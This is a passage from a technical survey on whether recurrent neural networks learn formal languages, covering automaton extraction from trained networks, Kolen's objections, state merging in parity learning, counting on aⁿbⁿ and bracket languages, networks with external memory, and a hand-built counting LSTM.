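| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 2 of 10 | 787 |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s right after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 7 of 10 | 213 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | 10 of 10 | 251 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 8 of 10 | 637 |
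| 6 | number of 1s minus number of 0s divisible by 3 | 3 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 5 | 5 of 10 | 595 |

The state counts include a trap state (a rejecting state with no way out) where the language needs one. Of the 70 runs, 42 succeeded. Pollack updated the weights only after going through all the strings, so the ten runs on each language differed only in their starting weights. Giles and colleagues may have had an easier time because they trained on 1,000 strings instead of about 20 and computed the full gradient, while Pollack passed the error back only one step.

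Even Pollack's successful networks did not learn the rules Tomita had in mind. None of the seven he examined matched the smallest automaton for its language. The network for language 1 accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s, because it had no trap to keep it rejecting the string. This is partly due to the training set, which contains 01 and 011 but no longer string of that form.

Pollack watched a network acquire the general rule for parity. He trained it on 13 strings of up to five symbols and tested it throughout training on long runs of 1s, where the correct answer changes at every step. At one stage it separated the training strings correctly, but on a long run of 1s its output settled at about 0.6 whether the number of 1s was odd or even. It still failed on long runs at epoch 84, but a small change in the weights at epoch 85 produced a bifurcation, and the output began to alternate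 indefinitely between two values. More training widened the gap between them.

The single unit hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁) behaves in the same way when w is negative. Its activation fades to zero at w = −0.9 but settles into alternating between +0.50 and −0.50 at w = −1.1. A test on short strings would not have revealed the change in Pollack's network, because the network already answered correctly on those strings before the change.

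### Kolen's objection

Pollack also tried to count his networks' states by dividing the hidden space into small cubes and counting those the network visited. For some languages, the count rose steeply as he made the cubes smaller. In the network for language 7, the visited points formed a fractal, a pattern with fine detail at every scale. Pollack thought such structure might help networks go beyond finite-state languages, since a network can track nested brackets with a single number that it halves at each opening bracket and doubles at each closing one. But with such structure, the number of states in an extracted automaton depends on the size of the cubes.

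Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) turned this into a general objection. Two hidden vectors are the same state only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction groups vectors by how close they are, but in some systems close vectors soon move far apart, and using smaller groups only delays this. One of his examples is the map x → 4x(1 − x), with output A when x is below 0.5 and B when it is above. Starting points of 0.300 and 0.301 give the same outputs for seven steps. At the eighth, the values are 0.45 and 0.72, so the outputs differ.

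Kolen showed the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three hidden units. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the output threshold, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network's state moves through. An automaton extracted from such a network would appear to make random choices, although the network is deterministic.

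His other argument is that how an observer divides up the space can determine what kind of machine they find. Suppose a dot sits on a spinning wheel, and at regular intervals we write r if it is to the right of a line and l if it is to the left. The record consists of runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. If we pool the records of wheels turning at many speeds, we get a context-free language much like aⁿbⁿ. If we divide the circle into three zones instead, the same wheels give us a relative of aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which has no context-free grammar. The example is less damaging than it looks, because the unbounded language belongs to the pooled collection, and a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences in the two-zone case.

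A companion paper, Kolen's *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), raises an objection that is harder to answer. Earlier researchers had used a grammar to show that training produces meaningful clusters of hidden states. Kolen ran strings from the same grammar through untrained networks with two hidden units and random weights. The hidden states still clustered according to the last two symbols. In this grammar, those symbols determine the state of the automaton, so the clusters matched the rule without any training. The cause is the contraction that Tiňo and colleagues later analysed.

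Kolen accepted extraction in one case, where the network is only a means of finding an automaton and its actual dynamics may not matter. The ten-state experiment succeeded by that standard. Whether the network itself follows the rule is a separate question, and some replies to Kolen are more relevant to it than others.

Giles and colleagues already addressed this objection by checking for agreement across runs. An automaton produced by one particular grid should disappear when the grid changes, but theirs recurred across three grids and two network sizes. Agreement doesn't rule out every other explanation, however, because networks with small random weights all tend to sort strings by their recent symbols. Languages such as parity and Tomita's fifth and sixth are safer tests because the oldest symbols in a string matter as much as the newest, so clusters based on recent symbols would not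 produce the right automaton.

Another reply is that a trained network need not have the sensitivity that Kolen described. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that with long enough training, networks can become true finite automata, because attractors form in the hidden space and shrink small differences between vectors. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, reported solutions that correctly classify strings of any length. Kolen's objection therefore applies to some trained networks and not others, so each network has to be checked for this sensitivity.

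### Queries and counterexamples

In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed building the automaton from the network's answers, using an algorithm called L*, which Dana Angluin had published in 1987. L* learns a language by asking a teacher whether particular strings belong to it, and here the trained network acts as the teacher. The answers go into a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. For Tomita's fourth language (no 000), part of the table would be:

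| Beginning | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 00 | yes | no | no |
| 000 | no | no | no |

L* treats beginnings with identical rows as one state, so the empty string and 1 share a state, and the table gives four states in all. This is Kolen's definition of a state, restricted to the endings in the table. L* then builds an automaton from the table and requests a counterexample, a string that the automaton and the teacher classify differently. If there is one, L* enlarges the table and builds a new automaton.

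A network can answer questions about single strings exactly, but nobody can compare it with an automaton on infinitely many strings. Failing to find a counterexample therefore does not prove that the two are equivalent. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, found that the extraction result depends heavily on which counterexamples come first.

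Their study compared L* with clustering on a much larger scale than the early work. They trained 3,600 networks according to the abstract, or 3,200 according to the methods section, with ten seeds for each setting. The networks were LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and an approximation of second-order networks that needs less computation. They were trained on Tomita's seven languages and four Dyck languages, which consist of nested brackets of two, three, six and eight kinds.

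The architectures differed most clearly on Tomita's sixth language. With six hidden units, the second-order networks reached the same accuracy from every seed, while the standard deviation was 16 percentage points for LSTMs and 24 for GRUs. The claim that starting weights hardly matter therefore held for second-order networks, which Giles and colleagues had used, but not for LSTMs and GRUs, the two most popular architectures. All ten of Pollack's networks had failed on this language, although they too had a weight table for each symbol. Dave and colleagues used 10,000 training strings instead of 21, which suggests that Pollack's failures came from the small training set or the shortened gradient rather than a limit of the architecture.

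L* and clustering extracted about equally accurate automata from networks that had fully learned a Tomita language. The researchers also stopped training some networks early, at about 85% accuracy. From these, L* sometimes extracted automata with more than 100 states for languages whose smallest automata have three or four, while clustering extracted automata close to the smallest size. Dave and colleagues count this as a strength of clustering.

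They are right if the aim is to recover the rule, but the result may support the opposite conclusion if the aim is to describe the network. A network that misclassifies about one string in seven is not running the correct four-state automaton, and an untidy automaton with 100 states may describe it more faithfully. The design of the comparison also favoured clustering, because for each network the researchers extracted five automata by clustering and kept the one that did best on strings labelled by the true rule. Settling the matter would require measuring how often each automaton agrees with the network, including when the network is wrong.

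The bracket languages pose another problem, because no finite automaton recognises them. Clustering produced automata with fewer than 50 states for these languages. With eight kinds of bracket, two levels of nesting already allow 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 different sequences of open brackets, so these automata could not have tracked the correct closing order even to that depth. L* did worse, and several of the automata it extracted from LSTMs and GRUs scored below chance. Lawrence, Giles and Fong also extracted automata from networks trained on English sentences, where the true rule isn't known.

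### Looking for the states of a known automaton

Researchers can avoid choosing a partition by starting from the correct automaton and testing whether its states can be decoded from the hidden vectors. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *Representing Formal Languages* for about 500 randomly generated finite-state languages, whose smallest automata had up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a network on strings inside and outside it, then fitted a decoder to predict the automaton's current state from the network's hidden vector.

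The decoders were not very accurate, and their accuracy fell as the automata grew. More flexible decoders did no better than linear ones, so the information was apparently missing or too tangled to decode. Accuracy improved when the researchers merged some states so that the decoder no longer had to tell them apart. At each step they merged the pair that improved accuracy most, and a few mergers were usually enough to reach 90%. Any merging makes the task easier, but random mergers helped less than the chosen ones.

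The merged states often had something in common. In a language of simple e-mail addresses, the first merger joined two states that each read a run of the letters a to d, but at different places in the string. In a language of dates, the mergers tended to join states at the same position. Michalenko and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a strong structural relationship between networks and automata.

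It is also evidence that many of these networks had not fully learned the rule. For any two states in the smallest automaton for a language, at least one continuation is accepted from one state but not the other, since otherwise the two would be a single state. A network with exactly the same hidden vectors for both states would therefore get some string wrong. Michalenko and colleagues note that a merged automaton accepts everything in the language and possibly more, which is how a good approximation would behave.

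### How networks learn parity for every length

These findings don't explain why gradient descent would produce an automaton at all, since training on short strings doesn't penalize errors on long ones. Van Rossem and Saxe studied this question by extracting automata throughout training on parity.

The researchers trained a network of 100 ReLU units on all strings of up to ten 0s and 1s, about 2,000 in total. The starting weights were a tenth of the size that a common scheme prescribes, and the objective was the squared error with no penalty on the weights. After each epoch, the researchers took the hidden vector at the end of each training string as a state, and treated two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation.

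At first the automaton had only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, which amounts to memorising the training set. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led back to an existing state, and the error dropped suddenly and at the same time on strings of all lengths. Giles and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 1991 when they extracted automata during training on Tomita's fourth language, as the number of states rose and then fell to the correct four.

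The explanation starts with the network's functions being smooth, so nearby hidden vectors produce similar outputs. The strings 11 and 0110 both contain an even number of 1s. If the network already gives the right answer after 11 but not after 0110, moving the hidden vector for 0110 towards the one for 11 improves the output after 0110. The move also helps on longer strings that begin with 0110, because any continuation has the same correct answer after 0110 as after 11.

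van Rossem and Saxe turned this into a model of two nearby hidden vectors that gradient descent can move freely, along with the functions that map them to outputs. If d is the distance between the vectors, its final value satisfies

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

A = d₀² − rN e₀²/d₀²

B² = rN D

Here d₀ is the initial distance, e₀² is the average squared difference between the two initial predictions, and D is the average squared difference between the correct outputs. N is the number of continuations in the training data, and r is a ratio of learning speeds. If the correct outputs differ after any continuation, B is above zero and the vectors stay apart. Otherwise B is zero, and the final distance is zero whenever A is negative. Two states therefore merge only if their correct outputs agree after every continuation in the data, they start close together relative to the difference in their predictions,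 and they share enough continuations.

The starting weights enter through d₀. Suppose the untrained network multiplies distances by an average factor G below 1 at each symbol. For this training set the condition for a merger becomes roughly

N / Gᵐ > K

where m is the length of the shorter string and K is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. For m = 7, the factor 1/Gᵐ is 128 if G = 0.5 but only 2.1 if G = 0.9. Mergers should therefore be easier with more data, longer strings and smaller starting weights.

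The experimental results were consistent with this. All 103,460 pairs of strings that merged had the same correct output after every possible continuation, and pairs merged only when both strings were longer than a certain length. Many pairs that could have merged did not. The finished automaton had far more than two states, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity automaton.

When van Rossem and Saxe used too few training strings or too large starting weights, the networks learned the training set but failed to generalise. They kept the tree and scored 50%, which is chance, on strings of 100 symbols. Accuracy jumped to 100% across a narrow boundary in the amount of data and the size of the starting weights. The architecture was the same on both sides of the boundary, so it cannot explain the failures. A poor local minimum cannot explain them either, because the networks that memorised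 also fitted their training data. Both solutions did equally well on the training objective, and the data and the starting weights determined which one a network learned.

Small starting weights thus favour predictions from recent symbols and also place the hidden vectors of long strings close together, so training separates only the vectors it must to fit the data. With large starting weights, the vectors are more distinct from the beginning, and the network can learn a separate answer for each string.

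In the simple model, two agreeing vectors approach each other steadily, so it does not explain the tree phase. van Rossem and Saxe suggest that the vectors of longer strings move faster because the same weights act on them more times. Two vectors can then move apart before they meet. In the experiment, the vectors of strings with very different lengths were indeed more likely to move apart first.

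Kolen would ask whether the 1% threshold created the mergers. The average distance between hidden vectors never fell during training, so the mergers did not come from a general shrinking of the space. The test on strings of 10,000 symbols is stronger evidence against that possibility. A small difference that grew by only 0.1% per symbol would be about 22,000 times larger by the end of the string, yet the network made no errors.

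Parity is a favourable case, because the correct output after each string shows which of the two states the rule is in. In other languages, two states can give the same output now but different outputs after more symbols, and the data contain no later outputs for strings of the maximum length. Van Rossem and Saxe report qualitatively similar results for random automata with up to seven states, and for parity with tanh units instead of ReLU, though they used even smaller starting weights in both cases.

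They also looked for mergers in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction with remainders. They found none in its hidden vectors, although its attention patterns first grew in number and then merged. A transformer has no recurrent map that could lead a merged state back to an earlier one, and other researchers have found that transformers do not learn parity for arbitrary lengths.

Merging states cannot produce an unlimited counter, even in a recurrent network. Two states merge only if every continuation gives the same result from both, and in aⁿbⁿ this is never true of states with different numbers of unmatched a's. A network that learns to count must therefore generalise in some other way.

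## Tests on longer strings: do trained networks count?

Researchers test whether networks learn to count by training them on short strings of a language such as aⁿbⁿ and running them on longer ones.

### Counting by oscillation

In 1995 Janet Wiles and Jeffrey Elman described a small recurrent network that had learned aⁿbⁿ without anything like an explicit counter. During the a's, one hidden unit moves around a resting value in shrinking swings. During the b's, another unit moves around its own resting value in growing swings. The second unit's starting point depends on how small the first unit's swings had become, so after more a's its swings need more steps to grow. Once a swing passes a threshold, the network predicts the end of the string.

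A linear version shows why the numbers of a's and b's come out equal. Let d be the signed distance from the resting value, starting at 1. Each a multiplies d by −0.5 and each b multiplies it by −2, so d returns to 1 only when there have been as many b's as a's.

| String | d after each a | d after each b |
|---|---|---|
| aaabbb | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0.25, −0.5, 1 |
| aaaabbbb | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.0625 | −0.125, 0.25, −0.5, 1 |

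In both strings d returns to 1 at the last b, so the output can predict the end whenever d exceeds 0.5 during the b's. The alternating sign helps because it keeps d at or below 0.25 during the earlier b's, whereas with factors of 0.5 and 2, d would already be 0.5 one step before the end.

*Learning to predict a context-free language* (Bodén, Wiles and colleagues, 1999) examined how reliably training finds this solution. The networks had two inputs, two hidden units with the logistic function and two outputs. The training data were a continuous stream of strings in random order, with n up to 10 and short strings more common than long ones. A run succeeded if the network learned to handle every n up to 12 within 20,000 strings. The researchers trained 47 networks for each of 40 settings, which differed in the learning rate, the target values, the order of the strings and the number of time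 steps through which the error passed back.

Bodén and colleagues report an average success rate of about 20%, although the rates they list for individual settings average closer to 14%. The best setting reached 60%. Success depended heavily on the number of steps through which the error was propagated back. In one configuration, no network succeeded with 5 steps, 53% succeeded with 10, and 6% succeeded with 12. They conclude that Elman's original training method, which does not unfold the network over many steps, should be unable to find the solution without additional constraints.

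The researchers analysed about 200 successful networks, and all of them counted by oscillation. The weights fell into eight clusters, all versions of one solution, because the two units can exchange roles and each unit can have its high and low values swapped (2 × 2 × 2 possibilities). Other solutions exist, but none of the training runs found one without oscillation. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) mentions one in its review of earlier work, in which a single hidden unit with carefully tuned weights can recognise aⁿbⁿ for n below 250. The low success rate at n = 12 is therefore due much more to the search than to the architecture.

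### Why the solution is hard to find and easy to lose

The linear version also shows how precise the weights must be. The middle column below gives the largest n for which d stays above 1% of the starting swing, assuming the output cannot use smaller swings. The last column is for the case where each b makes d grow 1% too fast and the threshold for predicting the end equals the size of the factor for a.

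| Factor for each a | Largest n above the 1% limit | First n with a wrong ending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6 | 72 |
| −0.7 | 12 | 38 |
| −0.9 | 43 | 13 |

A network can reach n = 12 only if the factor is about −0.7 or closer to −1. But the closer it is to −1, the more exactly the growth during the b's has to undo the shrinking during the a's.

A factor of −1 marks a bifurcation between fading swings and permanent alternation, the same kind that Pollack's parity network crossed. The solution needs the a-unit just on the shrinking side of this border and the b-unit just on the growing side, and Bodén and colleagues found the weights of their successful networks there. The input symbols move each unit close to the border when that unit has to count and away from it otherwise. In a network with small starting weights, both units are well inside the shrinking side, so training has to move one of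 them across.

The researchers also followed the weights during training. At first the weights moved smoothly towards the right region. Near its border the updates became erratic, and eventually a large simultaneous change in a bias and an input weight moved the network back out of the region. Further training can therefore destroy a solution the network has already found.

The irregularity remained when the researchers computed the gradient over all n from 1 to 10 together, so the mixture of string lengths did not cause it. The linear version suggests that it arises because any error in the b-unit's starting point grows along with the swing. If each b multiplies the swing by −1/0.7, ten b's make the error 35 times as large. A tiny change in the weight that connects the two units can therefore move the predicted end of many strings. Bodén and colleagues found that this weight was especially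 sensitive. In one test network, adjusting it together with two related weights made learning much more stable.

They expected any gradient-based method to have difficulty with this language. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they did not try gradient clipping, the later remedy for such oversized updates. They also judged success by a test that went only two steps beyond the training range, and a network that handles n = 12 may well fail at n = 20.

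### How far LSTMs count

An LSTM's memory cell avoids the crowding that occurs when the oscillating network has to fit more and more counts into a shrinking range. Its successive counts stay a full step apart however high the count goes, but the cell can still drift if its steps up and down are unequal.

In 2001 Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an LSTM variant on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 30, and it was correct up to n = 1,000. This is the longest aⁿbⁿ result for an LSTM in the comparison in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023). Gers and Schmidhuber made the task easier by showing the network, at each step of training, every symbol that could come next, not just the one that did. Suzgun and his co-authors describe two follow-up studies that found the solutions unstable. The largest n a network could handle rose and fell during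 training, and the starting weights had a significant effect.

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept or reject whole strings. Their LSTM learned from strings with n up to 100 and was correct up to n = 256, after which it began to accept strings with one b too many. If the output switches when the counter is half a step off, the counter's steps up and down differed by about 0.5/256, or 0.2%. At n = 100 the counter would have been off by only 0.2 of a step, too little to cause a mistake. Training stopped once the network made no errors on a held-out set within the same range, so training did not reduce the drift further.

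Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ with n from 1 to 30, 1 to 50 or 50 to 100, and repeated every experiment ten times with different starting weights. After each pass through the data, they tested the network on longer and longer strings until it had made five errors. Stopping at the first error, as is usual, would have been misleading, because networks trained mostly on long strings sometimes failed on very short ones and then handled many long ones correctly. Networks trained on a wider range of lengths handled longer strings. Some distributions of training lengths also helped, often the uniform one or one with many short and many long strings but few in between. Extra hidden units made the results more stable but did not reliably help the networks handle longer strings.

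The same group reported in 2019 that an LSTM with a single cell could learn Dyck-1, the language of nested brackets of one kind. Trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, it was correct on strings of up to 100. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde repeated the experiment in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) and added strings of 1,000 symbols. Their ten LSTMs were almost perfect up to length 100, but none processed any string of length 1,000 without an error.

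| Language | Network | Training strings | Result on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | LSTM, Gers and Schmidhuber | n up to 30 | correct up to n = 1,000 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | LSTM, Gers and Schmidhuber | n up to 40 | correct up to n = 500 |
| aⁿbⁿ | LSTM, Weiss and colleagues | n up to 100 | correct up to n = 256 |
| aⁿbⁿ | GRU, Weiss and colleagues | n up to 100 | accepts one b too many from n = 39 |
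| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | LSTM, Weiss and colleagues | n up to 50 | correct up to n = 100 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | GRU, Weiss and colleagues | n up to 50 | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |
| Dyck-1 | LSTM, El-Naggar and colleagues | length up to 50 | first error at symbol 917 on average |
| Dyck-1 | GRU, El-Naggar and colleagues | length up to 50 | first error at symbol 473 on average |

The rows are hard to compare, and the Dyck-1 results look better than they are. A bracket string's difficulty depends on its depth, the number of brackets open at once. If all balanced strings of a given length are equally likely, the maximum depth averages between 7 and 8 at length 50 and about 38 at length 1,000, so a string twenty times longer requires counting only about five times higher.

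El-Naggar and colleagues tested depth separately from length, using strings that open j brackets, close them all, and repeat this up to 2,000 symbols. The LSTMs did better when j was small. At j = 500, most of them failed shortly before the last closing bracket of the first group, as if the counter had reached zero too soon. A leaking forget gate would have this effect. Suppose the gate is 0.999 and each bracket moves the counter by 1. After 500 opening brackets the counter stands at 394, and it returns to zero after only 332 closing brackets. At depth 10, the same leak brings the counter to zero a tenth of a step early, which may not affect the output. An exact counter needs the forget gate at its limit of 1, but the researchers found saturated units in only a few of their networks.

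Their ReLU networks, which do not need saturation to count, failed differently. Most went wrong when the counter should have returned to zero, because their steps down were smaller than their steps up. Many ReLU networks did not learn the task at all, so the researchers trained 30 and kept the best ten. One of these ten was the only network of any kind to get any strings of length 1,000 right, and it got 4% of them. Lan and his co-authors list this result in their comparison as a ReLU network that reaches length 1,000.

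Training for 100 passes through the data brought no improvement over 30 in the networks the researchers tried. Among the LSTMs, those with a lower loss on held-out short strings tended to make their first error later, and the loss explained about half of the variation in where that error came. But the loss fell more and more slowly as training continued. For the ReLU networks, the loss explained less than a tenth of the variation.

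Number precision is an unlikely cause of these failures. Lan and colleagues point out that networks go wrong at counts in the low hundreds, and even 16-bit numbers can represent every whole number up to 2,048. They also mention later work by El-Naggar's group, in which training failed to find the counting weights in linear and ReLU networks too. For the ReLU networks, the group showed that these weights are not an optimum of the usual loss functions. If so, a better search would not help. The result for linear networks is relevant to state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that also update their state linearly. In many of those, however, the input can change the update's coefficients.

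Lan and colleagues built a benchmark to replace such scattered tests, with higher scores for networks that learn from less data. A network scores b if it learns from 1,000/b strings and then passes a test on 1,000 × b strings. The test starts just above the longest training string, so a network trained on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 17 and tested on 2,000 strings must handle n = 18 to 2,017. Adding a memory device such as a stack improved the results, but the networks still generalised slowly and only partly. Networks trained to minimise description length did better and needed less data on some languages but failed on others, possibly because the search did not find the best network.

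### Wrong strings that are almost right

El-Naggar's networks only ever saw valid bracket strings or the beginnings of them. A network that must also reject invalid strings can have an easy or a hard task, depending on how the experimenter makes them. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500, with ten seeds per setting and three kinds of wrong string. As a control, they left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the output layer. The average accuracies for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, in percent, were:

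| Wrong strings | Trained LSTM | LSTM with random recurrent weights | Trained second-order network |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 99.3 | 93.1 | 99.3 |
| a few edits away from a correct string | 90.2 | 78.6 | 97.3 |
| nearly correct, such as aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ | 74.4 | 74.5 | 82.1 |

The first row hardly tests counting. A random string of ten a's, b's and c's has its letters in the right order about once in 900 cases, and longer strings do even less often. A network can therefore score above 99% by checking only the order, which takes just a few states. On the nearly correct strings, where checking the order no longer helps, training the LSTM's recurrent weights did not improve the average score. Scores had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs, and the best run reached 87.5%.

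Dave and colleagues attribute this to the memory cell. In the LSTMs they inspected, the cell counted a run of opening brackets, but the count collapsed when a closing bracket arrived. The output layer receives only the hidden state, which is nearly the same for all high counts, so training does little to keep the cell's count accurate.

However, the networks' scores do not measure counting directly. The researchers say the second-order network has no mechanism for counting, yet it did better than the average LSTM on the nearly correct strings. Accuracy also stayed roughly level from length 41 to length 500. A counter that drifted would become less accurate on longer strings, so the level scores suggest that the networks relied on features that do not depend on length. The researchers also trained a one-layer transformer on the same data. Its accuracy stayed close to chance (50%), even when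 the wrong strings were random. Checking the order of the letters would have been enough in that case, so the transformer seems to have failed for some reason other than an inability to count.

### What a length test can show

One misclassified string shows that a network has not learned the rule. The type of error is better evidence of what the network does instead than the length at which the error occurs. The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues moved from accepting n b's to accepting n + 1, as a slowly drifting counter would. Their GRU for aⁿbⁿcⁿ accepted a string with one extra b and three extra c's at n = 9, far inside its training range, and none of its units visibly tracked a count.

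A correct answer on a long string limits how large the drift can be but doesn't rule it out. An LSTM that is right at n = 1,000 may still have steps that differ by just under 0.05%, in which case it would fail somewhere above 1,000. He and Wu (2027) prove a general form of this in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. If a network's answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as the input grows, such as a count or a position, then for every training length another network exists that behaves identically on all the training strings but answers differently on some longer one.

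A finite test can show whether a network has learned a rule if we know a limit on the number of states it can have. Two finite automata with j and k states that recognise different languages always disagree on some string of fewer than j + k symbols. If we knew that a parity network worked like an automaton with at most 20 states, correct answers on all strings of up to 21 symbols would prove that it had learned the rule. For an LSTM with ten cells and 32-bit numbers, the ten cell values and ten hidden values allow up to 2⁶⁴⁰ states, so the same proof would require strings too long to test.

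### Networks with an exact external memory

If drift is the main obstacle, a memory that cannot drift should remove it. He and Wu quote published benchmark results for networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The results support this prediction when the memory suits the task. On reversing a string, the best of 30 LSTM runs got 60.9% of the output symbols right, and the best network with an added stack got 100%. On writing a string twice in the same order, adding a stack did not help (52.8%), but adding a tape gave 100%.

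He and Wu also trained their own LSTMs, with 256 units, on the fifteen tasks of this benchmark. Nineteen runs learned the training lengths, and twelve of those stayed above 99% on the longer strings, all on tasks that a finite automaton can solve. Sorting a string of five kinds of symbol requires four separate counts. All three LSTM runs learned this task up to length 40 but averaged 90.6% beyond that. As in the older experiments, the count was good enough for the training lengths and then became unreliable.

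Their own network combines a trained GRU with a hand-designed memory. The memory has three clocks, each made of small cycles with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions that turn together, so a clock passes through 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 different readings before it repeats. At every step, the GRU can move each clock by up to two readings or reset it, and it stores a record labelled with the current readings. It can retrieve what it stored the last time a clock showed a given reading, but it never receives the readings as input. To reverse a string, the network learned to move a clock forward for each input symbol and back for each output symbol, so that it retrieved the stored symbols in reverse order.

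In one experiment, 14 of 15 such networks scored at least 99% at length 500 after training on lengths up to 40. The tasks were reversing and duplicating strings, stack operations, binary addition and arithmetic modulo 5, with three runs each. The one unsuccessful run, on binary addition, never learned the training lengths. He and Wu repeated a failed run up to six times in all, judging failure on the training lengths alone. The runs were "noise-free" only in that the researchers left out the random noise they normally added to the GRU's state during training. Because the clocks are exact by construction, the networks only had to learn how to use them, so the result does not show that recurrent networks had learned to count.

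In another variant, which gives more evidence about drift, He and Wu let the network's clocks stand between two readings, so that retrieving a record returned a blend of several neighbouring ones. All 15 runs learned the training lengths. At length 500, accuracy on the four tasks that require memory of earlier symbols fell to between 48% and 71%, while accuracy on arithmetic modulo 5, which needs only a running value, stayed above 99%. The controller, tasks and training lengths were unchanged, so blurring the memory was enough to make a solution that had worked at length 500 fail.

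Even the exact clocks have a limit, because their readings repeat after 2,310 steps and the network then retrieves the wrong record. For reversing random bits, He and Wu predicted an accuracy of (L + (n − L)/2)/n on strings of length n, where L is the number of different readings and n is larger than L. This gives 75% when n is twice L, and the measured accuracies differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average. When the researchers replaced the clocks with larger ones after training, networks trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error. The controller had learned a procedure that works at any length, but the finite clocks limit the length of string the whole network can handle.

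*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) gives similar results for controllers with an unbounded external memory. A controller with 4,335 parameters, trained on inputs of at most five symbols, was correct up to the test limit of 500 symbols on ten tasks that involve simulating Turing machines. The longest run required more than 15 million consecutive correct actions. Simple recurrent networks and GRUs, used as controllers, were also correct up to the test limits on binary addition and multiplication. Neither can count without bound by itself, so the controller's own ability to count seems to matter little when it has exact external memory.

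A network with exact memory can still learn the wrong rule. He and Wu trained three of their networks on binary additions of up to ten symbols, and all three used the external memory to learn the training set. On pairs of 100-bit numbers, none of them got a single sum right, and beyond the twentieth bit they were wrong 37% to 49% of the time. They had learned some other procedure that agrees with addition on short inputs. The same kind of network, trained on additions of up to 20 symbols, got at least 99.2% of the 100-bit sums exactly right.

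## Comparing trained networks with a correct network built by hand

Testing on longer strings can show that a trained network fails, but not why training produced that network. One way to investigate is to build a correct network of the same design by hand and check whether it scores better on the training objective. Lan and colleagues did this for aⁿbⁿ, comparing a hand-built LSTM with the best of 3,360 trained ones. They concluded that the problem lies in the usual objectives, because the correct network is not at a minimum of them.

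### A correct LSTM with three memory cells

The hand-built network has three memory cells and 108 parameters, most of them zero. Constants of 127 keep the input and forget gates open at every step. The sigmoid of 127 is only about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶ below 1, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1 and the cell update becomes cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + gₜ.

The third cell stores the number of a's minus the number of b's. Its weights of 127 from a and −127 from b produce the steps of +1 and −1 in the counting recipe of Weiss and colleagues. The first two cells each receive a 1 from the start marker and keep it.

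The output gate acts as a mask. Each of its three units has a weight of 254 from one symbol and a constant of −127, so its total input is +127 when that symbol arrives and −127 otherwise. The hidden state therefore shows the first cell after the start marker, the second after an a and the third after a b, each passed through a tanh. On aabb this gives:

| Symbol read | Count in third cell | Hidden state | Prediction |
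|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0 | 0.76, 0, 0 | a 0.7, end 0.3 |
| a | 1 | 0, 0.76, 0 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| a | 2 | 0, 0.76, 0 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| b | 1 | 0, 0, 0.76 | b |
| b | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | end |

The output layer turns these four patterns into the right probabilities for the four phases of a string. With more than one unmatched a, the last entry rises from 0.76 towards 1, which only raises the probability that the network assigns to b. A softmax cannot output exactly 0, so the construction uses 1/16,383 instead, and a symbol that is certain to come next gets a probability of about 0.9999. The network was right on every string up to n = 1,500, and the same reasoning applies to any n that the arithmetic can represent.

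### The best of 3,360 training runs

The trained LSTMs also had three hidden units. The researchers varied the size of the training set, the weight penalty, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the early-stopping rule and the distribution of the random starting weights. They ran each combination with five seeds, for a total of 3,360 runs, all with the same optimiser and learning rate.

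They chose the run with the lowest loss on validation strings with n from 22 to 71. They weighted these strings by probability, so those with n from 22 to 31 carried 97% of the weight and longer strings hardly affected the choice. The chosen run had trained on 950 strings with n up to 21, without dropout or a regularization penalty, and had stopped early.

This network handled every n up to 72. At n = 73 it predicted the end one b too soon. One of its memory cells had become an imperfect counter that dropped slightly below zero before the string ended. Its probabilities at the start of a string were also slightly off, probably because it had fitted the frequencies of short strings in the sample.

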